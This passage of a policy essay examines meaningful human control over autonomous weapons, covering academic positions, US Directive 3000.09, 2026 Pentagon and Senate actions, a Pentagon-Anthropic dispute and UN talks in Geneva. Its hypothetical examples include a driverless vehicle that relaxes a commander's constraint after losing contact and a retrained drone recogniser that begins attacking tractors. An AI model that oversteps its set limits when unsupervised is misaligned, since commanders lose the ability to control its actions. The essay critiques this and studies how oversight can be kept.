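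Horowitz and Scharre object that war has almost never met this standard. Since at least the catapult, soldiers have used weapons without a perfect view of the target area and without any way to recall a projectile after launch. A standard that most weapons in history fail does little to explain what is new about autonomous ones. It could also forbid weapons that make civilian casualties less likely. People control many simple devices without watching them, so an operator's absence during an attack does not by itself prove that nobody has control.

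The argument succeeds against the demand for full awareness, but it is less convincing about the power to abort. A thrown stone cannot change targets, whereas the drone may find a vehicle that nobody had seen when it took off, so more remains to be decided after launch. The ability to stop an attack therefore matters most when the person's original choice was least specific. Lacking that ability is less dangerous with a missile fired at one identified ship in open water than with a drone ordered to attack "tanks in this box".

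People also disagree about what it would mean for a weapon to fail the standard. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two positions. The first treats human control as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they can comply with the existing law of war. The second treats it as a separate requirement, so a weapon that fails it should be illegal even if it could obey every other rule. Suppose a future drone distinguishes tanks from tractors better than any crew. Under the first position, there may be no reason to forbid it. Supporters of the second have to explain what is still wrong, and they usually answer that no person would be accountable for the drone's mistakes, or that only a moral agent should decide to kill.

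The accountability answer is easier to test, because states can write rules about who is responsible for a strike and then see whether courts can apply them. A recogniser's accuracy is relevant to that answer but almost irrelevant to this part of the moral one, which no test result could settle because it does not depend on how well the drone performs.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. They object that such control defeats the purpose of autonomy, since it seems paradoxical to field an autonomous system and then restrict its autonomy. Constant supervision also slows decisions and needs a radio link that the enemy can jam.

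Their alternative, "meaningful human command", comes from mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits on risk, and lets them work out how. Hepworth and colleagues would give machines orders in the same way. They want designers and commanders to shape a machine's decisions through constraints and preferences rather than try to predict everything it will do, which they think may be impossible. An earlier paper by Kate Devitt used the same term for a different idea, in which people specify in advance what a weapon may do in various situations, much as patients leave instructions about their medical care.

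The main example of this idea is a fictional rescue. A soldier is badly wounded and enemy fire rules out a helicopter, so the commander sends the casualty to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks the partly covered one, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour around it would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it afterwards.

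For an evacuation, that is probably the right decision, because waiting could kill the soldier and an extra 7% probably will not. The example is a much less reassuring model for weapons. When the link failed, the vehicle relaxed one of its constraints to serve the commander's broader purpose. A drone that did the same might fire at a vehicle it would normally refer to the operator, and nobody can usefully approve or reject a strike after it has happened. When the invented drone loses contact, it flies to a meeting point without firing. That rule is safer because it gives the machine less freedom when nobody can check what it does.

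Command through intent also depends on how the machine classifies what it detects. A human lieutenant and a colonel mean roughly the same thing by "armoured vehicle", but the drone's parameters determine what it classifies as one, and each update can change that. In the story, the army had trained, evaluated and certified the vehicle for such missions months earlier, a step that overnight retraining would skip. Limits such as "stay inside this valley" do not have this problem, so a commander of a learning weapon would do well to express as much of the intent as possible as limits on place, time and number.

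Hepworth and colleagues are right that some interpretations of control are unworkable when the enemy is jamming the communications link. But the contradiction they describe arises only if control means continuous supervision. Horowitz and Scharre accept missiles that nobody can recall after launch, and Roff and Moyes allow another system to intervene. Much of what Hepworth and colleagues want, including trained commanders, certified machines and firm limits, would fit within those accounts of control. The main disagreement is about what a machine should do when it meets something unforeseen after losing contact. For a weapon, the cautious answer is usually to hold fire.

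### Can everyone share control and nobody have it?

Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes a strike by an autonomous weapon that kills six noncombatants, after which the public asks whether the operator was in control. The article calls this the wrong question because it leaves out the weapon's designers and the campaign planner who authorised its use in that area. They had opportunities to prevent the deaths long before the operator did.

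That is a good reason to involve more people, but it creates a new danger, because everyone can do their own part competently and still miss a fault. Suppose the overnight update has made the hypothetical drone more likely to attack tractors. The developers assumed that the testers would catch any new fault, but the testers checked tanks, as ordered. The commander saw that the new version had passed, and the operator assumed that the commander would not send up an unsafe drone. None of them knew how the drone would treat a tractor.

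Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise the planning-based approach for a similar reason. It can work for a fixed target known in advance. When a weapon searches for targets among civilians, the state still has a duty to protect those civilians, but its personnel cannot influence what happens after launch. They also warn that after an unlawful strike, everyone in the chain can argue that their role was limited and the machine was unpredictable, so a court may find that nobody had the intent or knowledge required for a criminal conviction.

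Horowitz and Scharre think divided control can work if responsibility is divided in the same way. One person may choose a target and another release the weapon, as long as each answers for their own part and neither trusts the other blindly. They still want a clearly identifiable person to make the decision to use lethal force. Roff and Moyes are stricter and require someone at the tactical level to judge each attack, whatever people higher up have already decided.

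Neither solution fully covers a retrained recogniser. The person at the tactical level may have had no part in the update and no way to know what it changed. Tracing, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe it, requires that others can trace the outcome to at least one person in the chain. To fill the gap, an army could name that person before each new version flies. The named person would need to see how the new version performs on tractors as well as tanks, know where the commander means to use it, and have the authority to ground the drone.

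## What governments require and have not agreed

Armed forces must follow their own governments' rules, but they don't have to adopt any theory of human control. The main American rule, a sentence in Directive 3000.09, has since 2012 required weapon designs that let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and the states that want one failed again in November 2026 to open negotiations.

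### Why Washington prefers "judgment"

American diplomats object to the word "control". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes three arguments they repeat at the UN talks. They say the law of war already requires human judgment in telling civilians from soldiers, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions. They also say a fixed standard of control would hold back American forces while their adversaries ignored it. Their third argument is that people remain accountable in any case, from the lawyers who review a weapon to the operators who use it.

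The diplomats add that the right amount of human input varies. A system defending against drones may need less than a loitering munition over a city. In March 2026 they proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care".

The choice of word matters for the invented drone. Suppose a commander studies the intelligence on a valley, considers the recogniser's test results and sends the drone to strike armoured vehicles there. Ten minutes later the radio link fails. The commander has still exercised judgment, but can now control the drone only through limits set before take-off.

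When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, it deleted several references to control. According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, an official said the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. The group prefers "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm.

Its more serious complaint is that the directive does not explain what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. Past decisions could clarify this, as court rulings do for vague laws, but outsiders have none to consult. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet needed the directive's senior review. In 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

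Human Rights Watch also criticises the new definition of an "unintended engagement", the kind of failure the directive is meant to minimise. The old definition covered force that damaged people or objects the operators had not meant to target, while the new one covers force used against such people or objects. If a missile hits the right tank but also wrecks a farmhouse, that damage seems to fall outside the new wording, although the official said the aim had been to broaden the definition. Both versions cover an attack on a tractor that a recogniser mistook for a tank.

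Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. Much therefore depends on what "appropriate" means. The Lieber Institute's article warns that a flexible standard can leave only nominal oversight when software produces more targets than people can examine. It recommends minimum review procedures and stricter requirements for high-risk functions.

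No single threshold suits both a ship's gun and a drone over a town, as the diplomats say. But the Pentagon could publish different thresholds for different uses, much as in the "if-then" rules, and still keep the flexibility it wants.

### Washington in 2026

On 9 January Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the order implied a reassessment of earlier restraints. The directive bans no type of weapon, so lawful uses could include use in a fully autonomous weapon that had passed its reviews.

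A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude, followed in February and March. The Pentagon wanted to remove contractual safeguards against using Anthropic's models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for any lawful purpose and said it would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. It then took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic. According to the Lieber Institute, OpenAI reached an agreement that referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

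An elected government has a better claim than a supplier to decide how its forces fight, and commanders cannot easily plan around a tool whose maker may forbid its use. But whether a model is reliable enough is a question of fact, and the developer may know more than the buyer about how the model fails. The form of a safeguard also affects how long it lasts. A ban in a contract lasts until both sides agree to change it, while a clause that refers to Pentagon policy may weaken when the Pentagon rewrites that policy, unless the contract specifies which version applies.

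In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without releasing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter on the future. The chapter foresees systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not include any.

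On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. It also orders yearly reviews "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems", according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Previously, a version could stay in force for up to ten years.

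Yearly reviews make sense for this technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that an AI policy can be outdated after six months. Horowitz told the same outlet that he was not very worried about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He also said Congress should put the human role into law.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, was more worried. On 12 June he sent Hegseth six questions, which Gallego's office published. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by the recommendations of decision-support software. He also asked whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. None of the questions was about retraining. Gallego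 had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

A Pentagon official said in a statement to NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". However, the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention by an operator after activation, so the statement is accurate only if activating the weapon counts as being in the loop.

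The Senate Armed Services Committee had meanwhile finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what the phrase requires. As Liang summarises it, weapons would have to:

- allow human supervision and some method of intervening or stopping;
- have fail-safes that enable manual control;
- give operators adequate monitoring data;
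- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee still supports autonomy and wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

If the first requirement means that a person must be able to stop every attack, it would forbid unsupervised weapons that the directive allows with senior approval. It would change much less if a stop button that works only while the radio link lasts is enough. The last requirement is hard to meet with learned software, which cannot record its logic in a readable form.

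The Senate committee would also rely on the Pentagon's testing office to confirm that weapons work as expected against "adaptive adversaries", although the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. In its version, the House committee mostly tells the Pentagon to consider such issues when it updates the directive. Liang thought it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate provisions.

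The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 version apparently still applies. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without making the new version public, as happened with the targeting doctrine.

The Pentagon has been faster to organise the use of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone efforts together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach initial operation by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

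### The draft in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems spent 2024 to 2026 drafting "elements of an instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the result will be a treaty. Its December 2025 draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which includes both "judgement", the word the United States prefers, and "control", which it rejects.

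The phrase "context-appropriate" allows the amount of control to vary, so the American objection to a single threshold is weak against it. The draft is stricter than the directive's sentence mainly because it lists measures. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, restrict these weapons to military objects, and make sure that people can deactivate the weapons in time or that the weapons can neutralise themselves.

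The phrase's position in the draft also mattered. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair moved it from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. This makes control look like an additional duty, but American delegates deny that it is one.

The draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. Under the draft, states should test weapons, including in realistic simulations, so that people understand what the weapons can and cannot do. States should also ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". They should review any modification that significantly changes the weapon's expected effects or how it identifies, selects and engages targets.

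The experts adopted their final report on 5 September 2026. It still requires human control and judgment, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text by removing references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to the design and development of weapons. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that the United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment.

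Austria gave a similar account a week later at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate complained that a few delegations had made "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The cuts matter most for weapons with learned software, which is harder to predict and explain.

One part of the result is stricter than the American directive. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair put on record before the adoption that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what people intend. A state could not exclude a drone from the UN definition merely by saying that its designers meant it for something else.

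States accepted the wording without agreeing on its effect. At the same meeting, Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a treaty.

### Two more years

The parties held their five-yearly review conference from 16 to 20 November. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Campaigners wanted the negotiations finished within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). By September, 76 states had backed negotiations on binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, about 55% of its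 members. That would win a majority vote, but under the consensus rule a single objection can block a decision.

The supporters' best argument is that the alternative is, as Austria warned, "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The American, Turkish and Austrian readings of one text differ, which suggests that the danger is real. Austria also argued that another round of discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing.

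The Red Cross wants binding rules to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict all others. The ban on unpredictable weapons could cover a drone that learns in flight, as well as one whose target-recognition software no longer learns but is used in a country it was not trained for.

Mother Jones names the United States, Israel and Russia among the opponents of binding rules. At the September preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. The delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does. More accurate weapons might do that, and a treaty could allow them by regulating how people use autonomous weapons instead of banning them all.

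The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a two-year mandate for experts to "elaborate" or "develop" an instrument (reports differ on the verb) and to recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate avoids the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity.

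The Red Cross also noted that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations. That number overstates support for a treaty, because they called for "an instrument", which need not be binding. But it shows that supporters could negotiate outside this convention, as other governments did for the treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could settle what its members mean by control, but it would not bind several of the armies most likely to use such weapons.

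### Britain, France and China

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This is close to the UN phrase, but "involvement" is weaker than "control", because someone who only approves the mission is involved in it. France wants to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest. China's 2022 paper describes acceptable weapons as always under human control, but it proposes a much narrower ban than that description suggests.

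France, Britain and China had less trouble with the UN text than their wording might suggest. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), France said it could live with the chair's draft of 3 September, but reminded others that it was not a treaty. Britain and China welcomed the final report the following week, and China added that it supported continuing to develop rules within the convention.

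### Which texts cover learning

| Text | Learning during a mission | Retraining between missions |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | Covered by general rules on testing changes | New senior approval if the algorithms differ substantially |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | No specific rule in Liang's summary | No specific rule in Liang's summary |
| UN draft, December 2025 | No significant change to mission parameters without a person | Legal review if the effect on targeting is significant |
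| China's paper, 2022 | Counts against a weapon if it exceeds human expectations | Not covered |
| French ethics committee, 2021 | Part of the definition of a fully autonomous weapon | Not covered |

The UN draft is the only one of these texts that both names machine learning and provides for a legal review when people modify a weapon's targeting. The final report seems to keep some limit on changes to mission parameters, since Turkey put its own interpretation of that limit on record. But neither text is binding, and the clause on learning has a gap.

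The Defense Science Board's rule that only people may change a mission's parameters has the same gap. If a drone adjusted its recogniser in flight and began to attack tractors, a government could argue that the mission's parameters, such as "armoured vehicles, in this valley, until six o'clock", had not changed.

The draft's clause on legal reviews avoids this problem because it refers to the functions that identify, select and engage targets. The experts could use the same words in the clause on machine learning, which would then apply to the recogniser as well as the commander's orders.
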